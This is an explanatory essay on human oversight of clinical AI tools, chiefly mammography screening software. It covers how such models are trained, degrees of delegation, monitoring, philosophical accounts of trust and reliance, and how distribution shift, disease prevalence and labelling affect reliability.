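# Human oversight of decisions delegated to AI: understanding how a model was trained and monitoring its use

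## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine and to oversee it?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and intervening when it puts people at risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to somebody. Oversight is needed because people delegate to machines, letting them perform tasks or make decisions that a person would otherwise have handled. Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and hospitals now face the same problem with AI tools that read scans.

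A radiologist in a breast screening programme opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and finds an AI reading next to it. With screening software from Vara, a Berlin company, the reading can include a draft report, an overlay on the image, a numerical score and a recommendation, according to the product's entry on Grand Challenge, a medical-imaging platform. If the overlay marks a faint shadow that she had passed over, she can act on the reading and call the woman back for further tests, check it by enlarging the region and comparing it with the images from the last visit, or ignore it. More often the score is low and she sees nothing either, since about 97% of screening mammograms are normal by Vara's count. She then has to decide how long to keep looking.

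The radiologist and her hospital are the operators because they use the system and are responsible for the result. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes her job as changing from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises what the software produces. To do that sensibly, she needs some grounds for relying on the software, which can come from knowledge of how its makers built it, monitoring of what it does, or both.

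### How a learned system is made

The radiologist's software is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules someone wrote for finding cancer.

The makers start by collecting examples and labeling each with the answer the model should give. *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization* describes one such collection, with images from 12,433 women. The researchers required surgery or a biopsy to confirm what any abnormality was, and more than two years of normal follow-up images when a mammogram showed none. They left out blurry images and women who had already had treatment such as breast surgery or radiotherapy. Every image came from the same model of scanner.

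The next step is to fit the model, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and produces a score between 0 and 1. The weights typically start random, so the early scores are useless. For each example, a training program compares the score with the label and computes a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the breast does contain a cancer, the penalty is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes receive a much larger penalty than mild ones. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the penalty, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the process with new batches of images many thousands of times.

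A model with enough weights can memorise its training images, so a low penalty on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. The makers therefore test it on cases not used in training and check its outputs against a reference standard, such as a biopsy result or what happened to the patient later. They also choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a case. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for unnecessary tests.

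Google's mammography system went through these steps in Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly passed 94.3% of the cases without cancer, against 95.2% for the human. Both detection rates look low partly because cancers that surfaced long after the mammogram counted as misses. The researchers then ran the same version on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. They found a distribution shift, meaning that the new cases differed from those used to build the model, so they had to reset the threshold.

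Makers keep changing a model after its release. They adjust thresholds, and sometimes refit the model on newer data and ship an update. Refitting changes the weights, so the old test results come from a model that the hospital no longer runs.

The makers of such a system can inspect every weight in it, but they cannot say what rules it follows. A single weight cannot be interpreted by itself, because it contributes a little to the score of every image and its effect depends on all the other weights. The fitting procedure lowered a penalty, which did not require it to produce anything like "irregular edges suggest cancer". Researchers can sometimes work backwards and recover part of what a model responds to, but the makers mostly learn how their system behaves as everyone else does, by running it on cases and looking at the results.

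### Degrees of delegation

How much the radiologist delegates depends on how the software is used. Several bodies have drawn up scales of delegation. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains US doctors' billing codes, classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous in *CPT Appendix S*. It accepted revisions to those categories in May 2026. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* pairs each of its levels with a form of oversight. Four degrees are enough to distinguish who checks what: advice, a decision with human approval, a decision with a human watching for exceptions, and a decision with only later audit.

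When a machine gives advice, the person makes the whole decision and treats the machine's output as one more piece of evidence. Vara's software worked this way in PRAIM, a study of German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports its results for 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same share of women. They chose for themselves whether to use the AI, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of readings.

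People who use software only for advice can still delegate more to it than they seem to. AHRQ describes a system that flags probable bleeding in CT scans of the head so that radiologists read those scans sooner. Radiologists still make every diagnosis, but the software influences which patients wait longer.

**Human approval.** The machine proposes a complete decision, which takes effect once a person approves it. The company Doctronic is running a pilot in Utah in which AI handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a first phase in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program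 in Utah*. The physicians were Doctronic's own and the sample was small, so the figure is a weak guide to how the system would perform elsewhere.

Radiology has a counterpart in First Read, an Aidoc tool that analyses chest X-rays and drafts preliminary report text. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the US regulator has granted it breakthrough status, which speeds up review but does not yet allow the tool to be sold.

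**Watching for exceptions.** The machine acts, and a person steps in when something looks wrong. In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm adjusts the background dose, and a pump delivers it, often while the patient sleeps. Gaube and colleagues list the patient's remaining tasks: answering alarms, noticing symptoms that do not fit the display, and suspending the automation if necessary. At meals, the patient still has to enter the carbohydrates and start the dose, so a single device combines two degrees of delegation. Some of these control algorithms are engineering formulas rather than learned systems, but the division of labour is the same. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for trials of AI that changes an infusion rate, a ventilator setting or something similar without a human authorising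 each adjustment, and counted 184 among 8,532 registered studies.

Under **later audit**, no person looks at the case before the decision takes effect, and perhaps nobody ever does. In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for a mode called Autonomous Triage. When the software classes a screening mammogram as clearly normal, it reports the result and no radiologist reads the images. MedTech Dive notes that all other examinations still go to at least one radiologist, while the European standard is two. An earlier system, IDx-DR, diagnoses diabetic damage to the retina without a clinician reading the images.

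There is less evidence for the new mode than the size of PRAIM, the company's headline study, suggests. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that PRAIM tested a different mode. Radiologists in the study read the images with AI support, so it does not show how the software performs when nobody reads them. Vara itself does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode at once. It compares the mode to an autopilot, with radiologists taking back control when a monitoring system alerts them. Unlike a pilot, who can correct the flight in progress, a radiologist who takes over reads the examinations that come next. A woman whose cancer the software missed last week keeps her normal result unless someone goes back to her images.

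An earlier wording of the AMA's scale, in its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, similarly separates levels by what a physician has to do. At one level, the physician must act before the machine's conclusion has any effect. At another, the machine starts the process and gives the physician a chance to override it. At the highest, the machine starts managing the patient, and a physician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. Asking what the radiologist has to do is useful too, because it shows that her inaction stops a decision that needs her approval but lets it through if she only watches for exceptions.

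The same software can be used with different degrees of delegation. Vara's product can advise radiologists in one programme and report normal mammograms on its own in another. Doctronic's pilot is meant to move from approval towards audit, though accounts of the schedule differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare reports a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases.

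### Two kinds of monitoring

Case-by-case review means that a person, usually the front-line clinician, checks each output before or soon after it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and illustrate it with software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The reporting radiologist compares the software's flag with the image, the patient's earlier scans and the clinical picture, and overrides the flag if it is wrong. This protects the patient whose scan is being read, but it uses up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

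Performance monitoring tracks a system's error rates over many cases, by sampling or by comparison with later outcomes. In the head CT example, senior radiologists, safety and quality teams and the system's designers do this, and might meet weekly or monthly to review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports. They can find problems that no single scan would reveal, such as a higher miss rate in one group of patients or a slow decline in performance after a change of scanner. They can also have the model retrained or suspend its use for some patients, which a radiologist in the middle of a shift cannot do. But their findings come too late to help the patients whose cases revealed the problem, and an average can hide a small cluster of serious errors.

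Software can do part of this work. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. If a signal goes outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Some of the data it needs arrives late, because a cancer that the screening software classified as normal may not be found until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

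Case-by-case review and performance monitoring inform each other, and one person can contribute to both. A radiologist who overrides a false flag has reviewed a case. If she also reports that the software keeps flagging old surgical scars, the safety team can count those errors. The balance between the two depends on how much is delegated. A person who must approve every decision reviews every case, while one who watches for exceptions reviews only the cases that attract attention. When decisions are only audited later, oversight depends almost entirely on performance monitoring. Some philosophers go further and argue that trusting a system means no longer monitoring it.

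Even when case-by-case review is formally required, it can also fail because the reviewer may not be checking properly. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, and missing failures as a result. Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. A radiologist who spends two seconds on a low-scoring mammogram and misses a tumour shows complacency. If she sees signs of a tumour but still reports the image as normal because the score is low, she shows automation bias.

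### Three senses of "understanding the model"

People who say that a clinician should understand the model before relying on it may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that she should know how the software's makers trained it: which patients and scanners the images came from, who or what supplied the labels, and which cases the makers left out. If she learns that every training image came from one make of scanner and her clinic uses another, she has a reason for caution before she sees the software make a mistake, though she still won't know how often it will make one.

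They may mean that she should know how well the software performed in tests. She can use its sensitivity (the share of cancers that it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it passes) to plan for errors without knowing anything about the training. But these figures are averages over the test cases and may not hold in a different setting, as the Google system's need for a new threshold shows.

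Or they may mean that she should have an explanation of one output. In imaging this is often a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the score. It might show her that the score came from the shadow in the breast and not from a marker at the edge of the film. She still has to judge whether the shadow is a cancer. The map can also mislead her, and Gaube and colleagues list misleading saliency maps among the ways oversight technology itself can fail.

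Rules and guidelines do not always require the same thing. AHRQ describes a US proposal under which users of AI decision support would have access to information about the training data, about how to use, update and maintain the algorithm, and about its performance in testing and, where available, on local data. The proposal does not call for explanations of individual outputs. In practice, a radiologist may use a saliency map every day to interpret individual outputs without ever having seen the test results or a description of the training data.

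## Why would an operator need to understand the training or else keep monitoring?

Suppose the radiologist stops looking closely at mammograms that get a low score. She then relies on the software to be right about women whose images she has barely seen. On one view, she may do this only if she understands how the makers trained the software, and otherwise she has to keep checking. The argument for that view has four steps:

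1. An operator who accepts an output without checking it relies on the system being right about a case she has not examined.
2. If a mistake could harm someone, she needs good evidence that the system is reliable for cases of that kind.
3. Knowledge of how the makers trained the system can supply this evidence, and nothing else can.
4. If she lacks the evidence, she has to check the outputs herself.

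An operator cannot tell from a low score alone that it is correct. As the philosopher Andrea Ferrario notes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the right answer is usually unavailable when she has to decide. If she had it, she would not need the software. She can check the score by asking a colleague or running another test, but this only gives her more evidence.

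A radiologist has no basis for deciding to stop checking the software's outputs unless she knows roughly how often they are wrong. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, q the share of those errors that a check would catch, h the harm that an error does, and c the cost of a check, in the same units as h. Checking is worthwhile when p × q × h is greater than c. Suppose the software misses a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 low-scoring mammograms, and a two-minute check would find half of the missed cancers. The hospital's radiologists then spend about 67 hours checking for each extra cancer found. If the software misses a cancer in 1 of every 100, they spend under 7 hours.

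There are exceptions, such as a clinic with no radiologist on duty, which may do better with a poorly tested tool than with nobody reading the scans. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) calls such reasons for relying on a system pragmatic, because they concern what the person gains by relying on it rather than whether it works. The clinic is still taking a risk, though it may be a sensible one.

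The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that only knowledge of the training can be evidence. A long record of correct results seems to be evidence too, and many people rely on machines on that basis alone.

### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Several philosophers would say that the radiologist who stops checking has started to trust the software. In 2010 Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed an account of trust between software agents, in which an agent chooses a partner based on its past performance and then saves effort by not supervising it. Annette Baier had a similar idea about people. On her view, someone who checks an accountant's work line by line does not trust the accountant very much.

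Ferrario and colleagues turned this idea into definitions that cover both people and machines. Their central term, "control", means gathering or processing further information about whether the trusted party is reliable.

*Simple trust* is a willingness to rely on someone or something for a task without planning any further control. It requires no belief about reliability. A tourist who doesn't speak the language and follows a stranger's hand gestures to find his hotel has simple trust in the stranger.

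*Reflective trust* is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, meaning that its properties give one good reason to rely on it without control. A person can hold this belief and still keep checking. For example, two co-workers from countries that have been at war may each have plenty of evidence that the other is competent and still be unable to stop feeling suspicious.

*Paradigmatic trust* combines the two, so that the person believes the other party to be trustworthy and also leaves it alone.

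None of this rules out past checking. A manager who checked a consultant's work for years can trust him fully once she stops, and those years of checking may be why she can. Trust is also specific to a task. In one of their examples, a data scientist has good grounds for trusting her model's predictions because she helped to build it, but she doesn't know whether it will help her client's business. A radiologist could likewise have good grounds for trusting software to point out suspicious shadows, but not for trusting it to clear women without a second look.

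Taddeo's definition required a guarantee that the trusted party would perform as expected. Ferrario and colleagues think this is too strict, and require only a belief, held with some confidence, that relying on the other party will be beneficial. Under this looser definition, the belief may be false or badly founded. They accept that even paradigmatic trust, the most complete form, can be irrational, so a radiologist could have it in a tool that does not work. The definitions describe what people do when they stop checking, but whether they should have stopped depends on their evidence.

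### Four physicians

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi set a standard for the belief that a tool is trustworthy. The belief should be justified, which means that it rests on good evidence, and warranted, which means that the tool's actual reliability causes it. They take the term "warranted" from the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues. Experimenters can look for this causal link by making a tool more or less reliable and seeing whether people's trust in it changes accordingly.

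Ferrario and Loi then cross the belief with the amount of monitoring, which gives four physicians.

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief that the tool is trustworthy** | The trained physician has used the tool many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers | The careful physician thinks the tool does what it promises, provided that someone catches its obvious errors |
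| **No such belief** | The enthusiast likes the interface, or has heard good things from colleagues | The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used the tool |

Only the enthusiast violates the principle that one should have evidence or else check. If the tool happens to be good, his patients do as well as the trained physician's. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on misplaced trust, discusses a similar case, in which a patient trusts a reliable system merely because it is convenient to use. But this habit carries over to unreliable systems, which can be just as convenient.

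The sceptic has no evidence that the tool works, so he rightly checks everything. Those checks are also how he would get evidence. The careful physician has good grounds for his belief but still checks. He believes that the tool works under supervision, so his evidence gives him no reason to stop supervising it.

The trained physician has watched the tool make mistakes over many cases and has talked to the engineers who built it. Ferrario and Loi do not say how much each contributed to his evidence. From those cases, he knows roughly how often the tool fails and on which patients. Talking to the engineers about its internal logic can help him guess what it will do with a patient unlike any he has seen, but it does not give him an error rate.

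In practice, monitoring comes in degrees, and people also stop checking a tool for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about it. Ferrario and Loi mention a physician who has read about a tool's good test results in a journal and wants to supervise it but is not free to. He has good evidence and does little monitoring, yet they do not count this as trust because the evidence is not why he leaves the tool alone. A hospital that measures only how often its staff check a tool could easily conclude that they trust it when they are actually overworked.

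### A physician who sees training statistics and stops checking

In a footnote, Ferrario and Loi describe a physician whose AI tool gains a function that lets him view summary statistics about its training data. As a result, he stops validating the tool's outputs. They call this overtrust, meaning more trust than the tool's trustworthiness supports.

Such statistics might give the number of patients, their ages and the share who had the disease, but not an error rate. Although the physician now knows more about the tool, he has learned nothing about how often it is wrong, which he would need to know before he stopped checking it. Ferrario and Loi argue more generally that understanding a model better does not by itself justify monitoring it less. They would think it a mistake to prefer an explainable model tested on limited data to an opaque one that had succeeded on many more, and more varied,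 cases.

They class the physician's trust as warranted though not justified, which seems generous. An unreliable tool could display the same statistics, and he would presumably have stopped checking that one too.

The statistics could still give him a reason to check more, just as a mismatch of scanners gives the radiologist a reason for caution. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient from an ethnic minority who is justified in distrusting a diagnostic system because its makers trained it only on other populations. But when the training data do match the case, that removes only one of many reasons for concern. This counts against the view that understanding the training entitles someone to stop checking, even before considering what else facts about the training can predict.

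### Explanations help the physician and the tool as a pair

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations of single outputs are not a substitute for checking, because using an explanation is a way of checking.

In one example, an experienced dermatologist disagrees with an AI about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the AI because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then checks a saliency map and finds that the pixels that contributed most to the AI's answer are far from the lesion. He concludes that the AI is probably wrong and follows his own judgement.

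The map improved the combined performance of the dermatologist and the tool, a pair that Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. It did not change the tool itself, which will make the same mistake on the next such image. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations can support a patient's trust in the pair, but do not justify the physician in using the tool without monitoring it. To trust medical AI, the public must be able to trust physicians to keep monitoring it.

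Developers also use explanations to find and fix faults before release, which improves the tool, as Ferrario and Loi accept. But the evidence of that improvement comes from retesting the tool, and a physician who has the new test results gains nothing by learning how the developers found the fault.

A harder problem for the dermatologist is that the map may be inaccurate. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that a second algorithm produces the explanation, and that the user usually understands it no better than the first. The explanation can leave out variables that mattered. If the map is wrong, the dermatologist may have abandoned a correct diagnosis. He also consulted the map only because he disagreed with the AI, so if both had missed the cancer, he would have had no reason to look at it. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that they reason from first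 principles, and experiments would have to settle whether physicians with explanations catch more errors.

### Tested reliability without understanding

Durán and Jongsma argue that people can be justified in relying on a system without understanding it. No person can follow every step of a large model's computation, and they see no need to try. They defend computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek first worked out for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if those results come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

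Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can explain how the system calculated it.

The formal version of the theory compares two probabilities. The next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable one whose earlier results came out right by luck. Imagine two dosing systems that have each got the last 20 patients right. One has a sound method and the other has been lucky. Their records are identical, but only the sound one is likely to get patient 21 right. The staff therefore need signs that distinguish a sound method from a lucky run, and the theory lists four:

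- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers find out whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for example of a bad simplification.
- **A history of use.** The system and the methods behind it have succeeded or failed in earlier applications.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists have judged the system and its results.

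Durán and Jongsma give most weight to expert knowledge, since medicine depends heavily on it. They are less clear about whether understanding has any role. They write in one place that more transparency is not always necessary, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi noticed the conflict and think the first statement fits the theory better.

A radiologist could not do most of this work herself. She would have to rely on what developers, regulators or her hospital's safety team tell her. That is normal in medicine, and *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* accepts approval by a drug regulator as a substitute when people cannot assess a system themselves. But her evidence is then only as reliable as the institution that supplies it.

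Defenders of opaque systems often compare them to drugs. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. In both cases the evidence that the drug works is better than any theory of why it does.

Treatments based on theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because more of them developed lung cancer and died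 than in the comparison group. A doctor who insisted on a convincing explanation and neglected the trials would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones, a preference that some writers call a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and an accurate tool they refuse to use will not help their patients.

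The comparison with drugs shows that people can be justified in relying on something they don't understand. But unlike aspirin, a learned system can change with every update. Regulators also keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. So anyone who wants hospitals to treat AI tools like drugs should also want hospitals to keep monitoring how the tools perform.

### A test record covers only cases like those tested

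The main reply to computational reliabilism is that a record of success is little evidence of reliability in cases of a different kind. Durán and Jongsma partly concede this, noting that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Using a tool can also change the cases it handles. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Tests on past patients would therefore have confirmed the prediction. But if a hospital had then used the scores to decide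 who needed intensive care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made their scores low. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

Here understanding revealed a danger that more testing on the same sort of data would have missed. But the example does not restore the original argument, because the researchers needed to know how hospitals treat asthma and to have a model simple enough to inspect. A summary of the training data might have shown only that some of the patients had asthma.

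To judge whether a test record applies to her own patients, the radiologist mainly needs to know who the test patients were. If the developers trained a tool on images from one brand of scanner and then tested it successfully on another, the record covers the second brand too. Her hospital can also run the tool on its own past mammograms with known outcomes. With enough cases, this would give the hospital a local error rate without any knowledge of the training. Facts about the training are most useful when there are too few test cases, as with a rare cancer or a newly installed scanner.

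The demand to "keep monitoring" is also ambiguous, since it can mean reviewing each case or tracking the system's overall performance. Case-by-case review makes up for a lack of evidence about how well the system performs, whereas performance monitoring produces that evidence and can eventually justify less review. An operator who understands nothing about the training therefore has to check every case only until somebody has a good enough record of the system's performance, and somebody has to keep that record up to date.

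An operator with excellent evidence that an output is correct can stop checking it, but must still decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first.

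### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to the word "trust" here. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He compares two examples. Stan, a burglar who has watched a house for a month, counts on its owner, Jane, to leave at nine next Monday. Brendan is in pain and confident that his doctor of 15 years will help. Both men rely on someone, but it would be strange to say that Stan trusts Jane.

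Philosophers disagree about what Brendan has that Stan lacks. It may be the belief that the doctor means him well or that she considers his interests because they are his, or it may be that his trust places her under an obligation. Hatherley thinks that AI doesn't qualify for trust on any of these accounts, since it has no motives and nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. We are confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, but we do not trust it to. He would prefer people to speak of reliable AI, and he worries that patients will lose something valuable if machines take over judgements that their doctors used to make.

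The usual reply to the objection that trust cannot apply to machines is that it assumes its conclusion by defining trust to involve goodwill or obligation. Ferrario points out that applying ideas about human relationships to machines is a choice that needs defending. Those ideas have counterexamples even among people, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. If trust is defined instead as reliance with little monitoring, a physician can trust a tool without attributing any human quality to it. *Intentional machines* (2022) defends trust in AI differently, arguing that AI systems carry the intentions of the people who made them, so trusting them is not a confusion.

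Hatherley's view still has a practical advantage, because talk of trusting a tool can make it sound as though the tool could be at fault. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a recent article on clinical reasoning, observes that a colleague who lets us down has betrayed us, whereas a bridge that collapses has only failed. When software misses a cancer, the makers, the hospital and the radiologist have to answer for it.

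In *Before and beyond trust* (2021), Kerasidou and colleagues focus more on whether it is wise to promote trust in machines than on whether such trust is possible. Trust leaves people exposed if it is misplaced. Public bodies and technology companies have worried about a lack of public trust in AI, and Kerasidou and colleagues think this draws attention away from what would make the technology deserve trust. They want reliance on AI to be backed by strong laws and regulation, from which trust might later grow. This fits the case of the radiologist, who mostly depends on evidence that other people hold. A law that requires makers to test their systems and correct problems protects her patients whether or not she trusts them.

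Ferrario proposes keeping both "trust" and "reliance" but treating reliance as the basic concept. Trust is then a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system. It rises as the person monitors the system less, and also as she grows more confident that it will succeed. Good reliance is appropriate, efficient and calibrated. It is appropriate if the person follows the system when it is right and her own judgement when it is wrong, efficient if she doesn't waste time and effort, and calibrated if it results from what the system can do.

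Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he also reads the technical documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him an interface that shows details such as the retraining schedule. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but much less efficient, so by this measure he trusts the tool less.

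Researchers can measure monitoring, which is an advantage of the proposal, although Ferrario concedes that they have yet to test the full measure systematically. If all reliance involves some degree of trust, however, then Stan does trust Jane a little, which is awkward for the proposal. Bob also looks wasteful only because we have been told that his colleagues get the same results. Nobody on the ward knows that at the time, and a colleague who checks less may just have had easier patients. Ferrario allows that what Bob learns from his interface could later justify checking less, but he adds that a system may become less trustworthy over time, and Bob would then have to check more again.

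## What does knowledge of a model's training reveal, and what does it leave out?

The radiologist reads a description of her software's training data to look for differences between those data and her own patients. Any such difference is a distribution shift, and different kinds of shift cause different mistakes. In covariate shift, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes as common in medical imaging, the images change but the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same. For instance, a new scanner might make every picture slightly darker, while a given shadow is as likely to be cancer as before. In prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In annotation shift, the people who label the images apply a different rule.

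Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) argue in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that people can seldom reason about such problems without knowing how researchers collected the data. It is especially useful to know who was in the data, how common the disease was, what the labels recorded, and when and on what equipment the hospitals took the images.

### Who was in the data

A model has little chance to learn about patients left out of its training data. The collection of mammograms from 12,433 women, for example, excluded anyone who had already had breast surgery or radiotherapy. Both treatments can leave scars that resemble a tumour. A radiologist who knows about the exclusion can expect less reliable scores for these women and read their images without the software's help.

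Sometimes patients are missing from a dataset because of how researchers obtained the labels. A biopsy is the best evidence that a mole is a melanoma, but as Castro and colleagues point out, dermatologists take one only if the mole looks suspicious. A dataset of biopsied moles therefore contains few ordinary ones. If a company trained a model on those data and put it in a phone app, most of the moles people photographed would be of a kind rare in the training data.

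The other main example is a model that outlines brain tumours and has learned mostly from scans of older patients. Younger patients' brains differ in size and appearance, and they have a different mix of tumours. A hospital with younger patients can therefore anticipate problems, though the model might still work well on their brains.

### How common the disease was

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its makers tested it on 1,000 patients, half of whom were ill. It flagged 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results were right. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom are ill. It flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 positive results are right, or about 16%, even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

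In general, if π is the share of patients who are ill, the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

A positive result is much less reliable in a clinic where the disease is rare than it was in the makers' test, but a negative result is more reliable. In the makers' test, 50 of the 500 negative results were wrong (10%). In the clinic, 2 of 884 are wrong (about 0.2%).

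The scores need correcting too. If half the training patients were ill, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the patient is ill. In the clinic, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. Dividing the 9 by 49 gives corrected odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. An operator who knows both disease frequencies can do this on paper, while none of the other three facts leads so directly to a number.

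The effect can be just as large with real patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays counted as showing pneumonia. They set the threshold at each hospital so that the model caught about 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of its positive results were right. At the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, only 1.4% were right. The model was also worse at telling patients with pneumonia from those without it at the NIH, but this explains little of the drop. Even with the same error rates as at Mount Sinai, only about 2% of its positive results at the NIH would have been right, because pneumonia was so much rarer there.

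### What the labels recorded

A model learns to reproduce its labels, whatever they record. To find out what the labels record, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether a label would have been different if somebody had edited the image before it was labelled. A biopsy result would stay the same because the pathologist examines tissue, but a radiologist's outline of a tumour would change because she draws it on the image. A model trained on such outlines learns to draw them as those radiologists do, and the radiologists may be wrong about where the tumour ends.

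A similar problem arises in screening. If "healthy" means only that two radiologists saw no cancer, some cancers in the dataset will be labeled "healthy", and the software will learn to label similar cancers the same way. Tests that use the same kind of label will not reveal the problem, because they count the software's answer as correct when it repeats the radiologists' mistake. The researchers who built the mammography collection avoided much of this problem by requiring more than two years of normal follow-up for a "healthy" label.

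Labels can also contain information that isn't in the image. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" in a report may have relied partly on a blood test. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) observes that software that reads clinical notes often has labels that are further removed from the patient, such as billing codes. Software trained on these codes learns to predict what a hospital billed for, which is related to but not the same as what the patient had.

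The disease frequency also depends on what counts as a positive label. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues used software to read the radiologists' reports, and it counted an X-ray as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other hospitals were stricter. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, many of them too unstable to travel to the radiology department, but part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may just reflect its looser labels. An operator who put 34.2% into the formula above would be using how often reports raised pneumonia as a possibility, which is not quite the same as how often patients had it.

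### When and on what equipment

In the example from Castro and colleagues, the brain tumour model was trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner. Many hospitals use 1.5-tesla scanners, which produce images of a different quality. A hospital that knows which scanners produced the training images can see the mismatch before it buys the software, and can check again whenever it replaces a scanner.

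The dates of the training data are useful to know because medicine changes. Hospitals adopt new treatments and record systems, and new diseases appear. If all the training images for a chest X-ray model date from before 2020, the model had no examples of COVID-19 to learn from.

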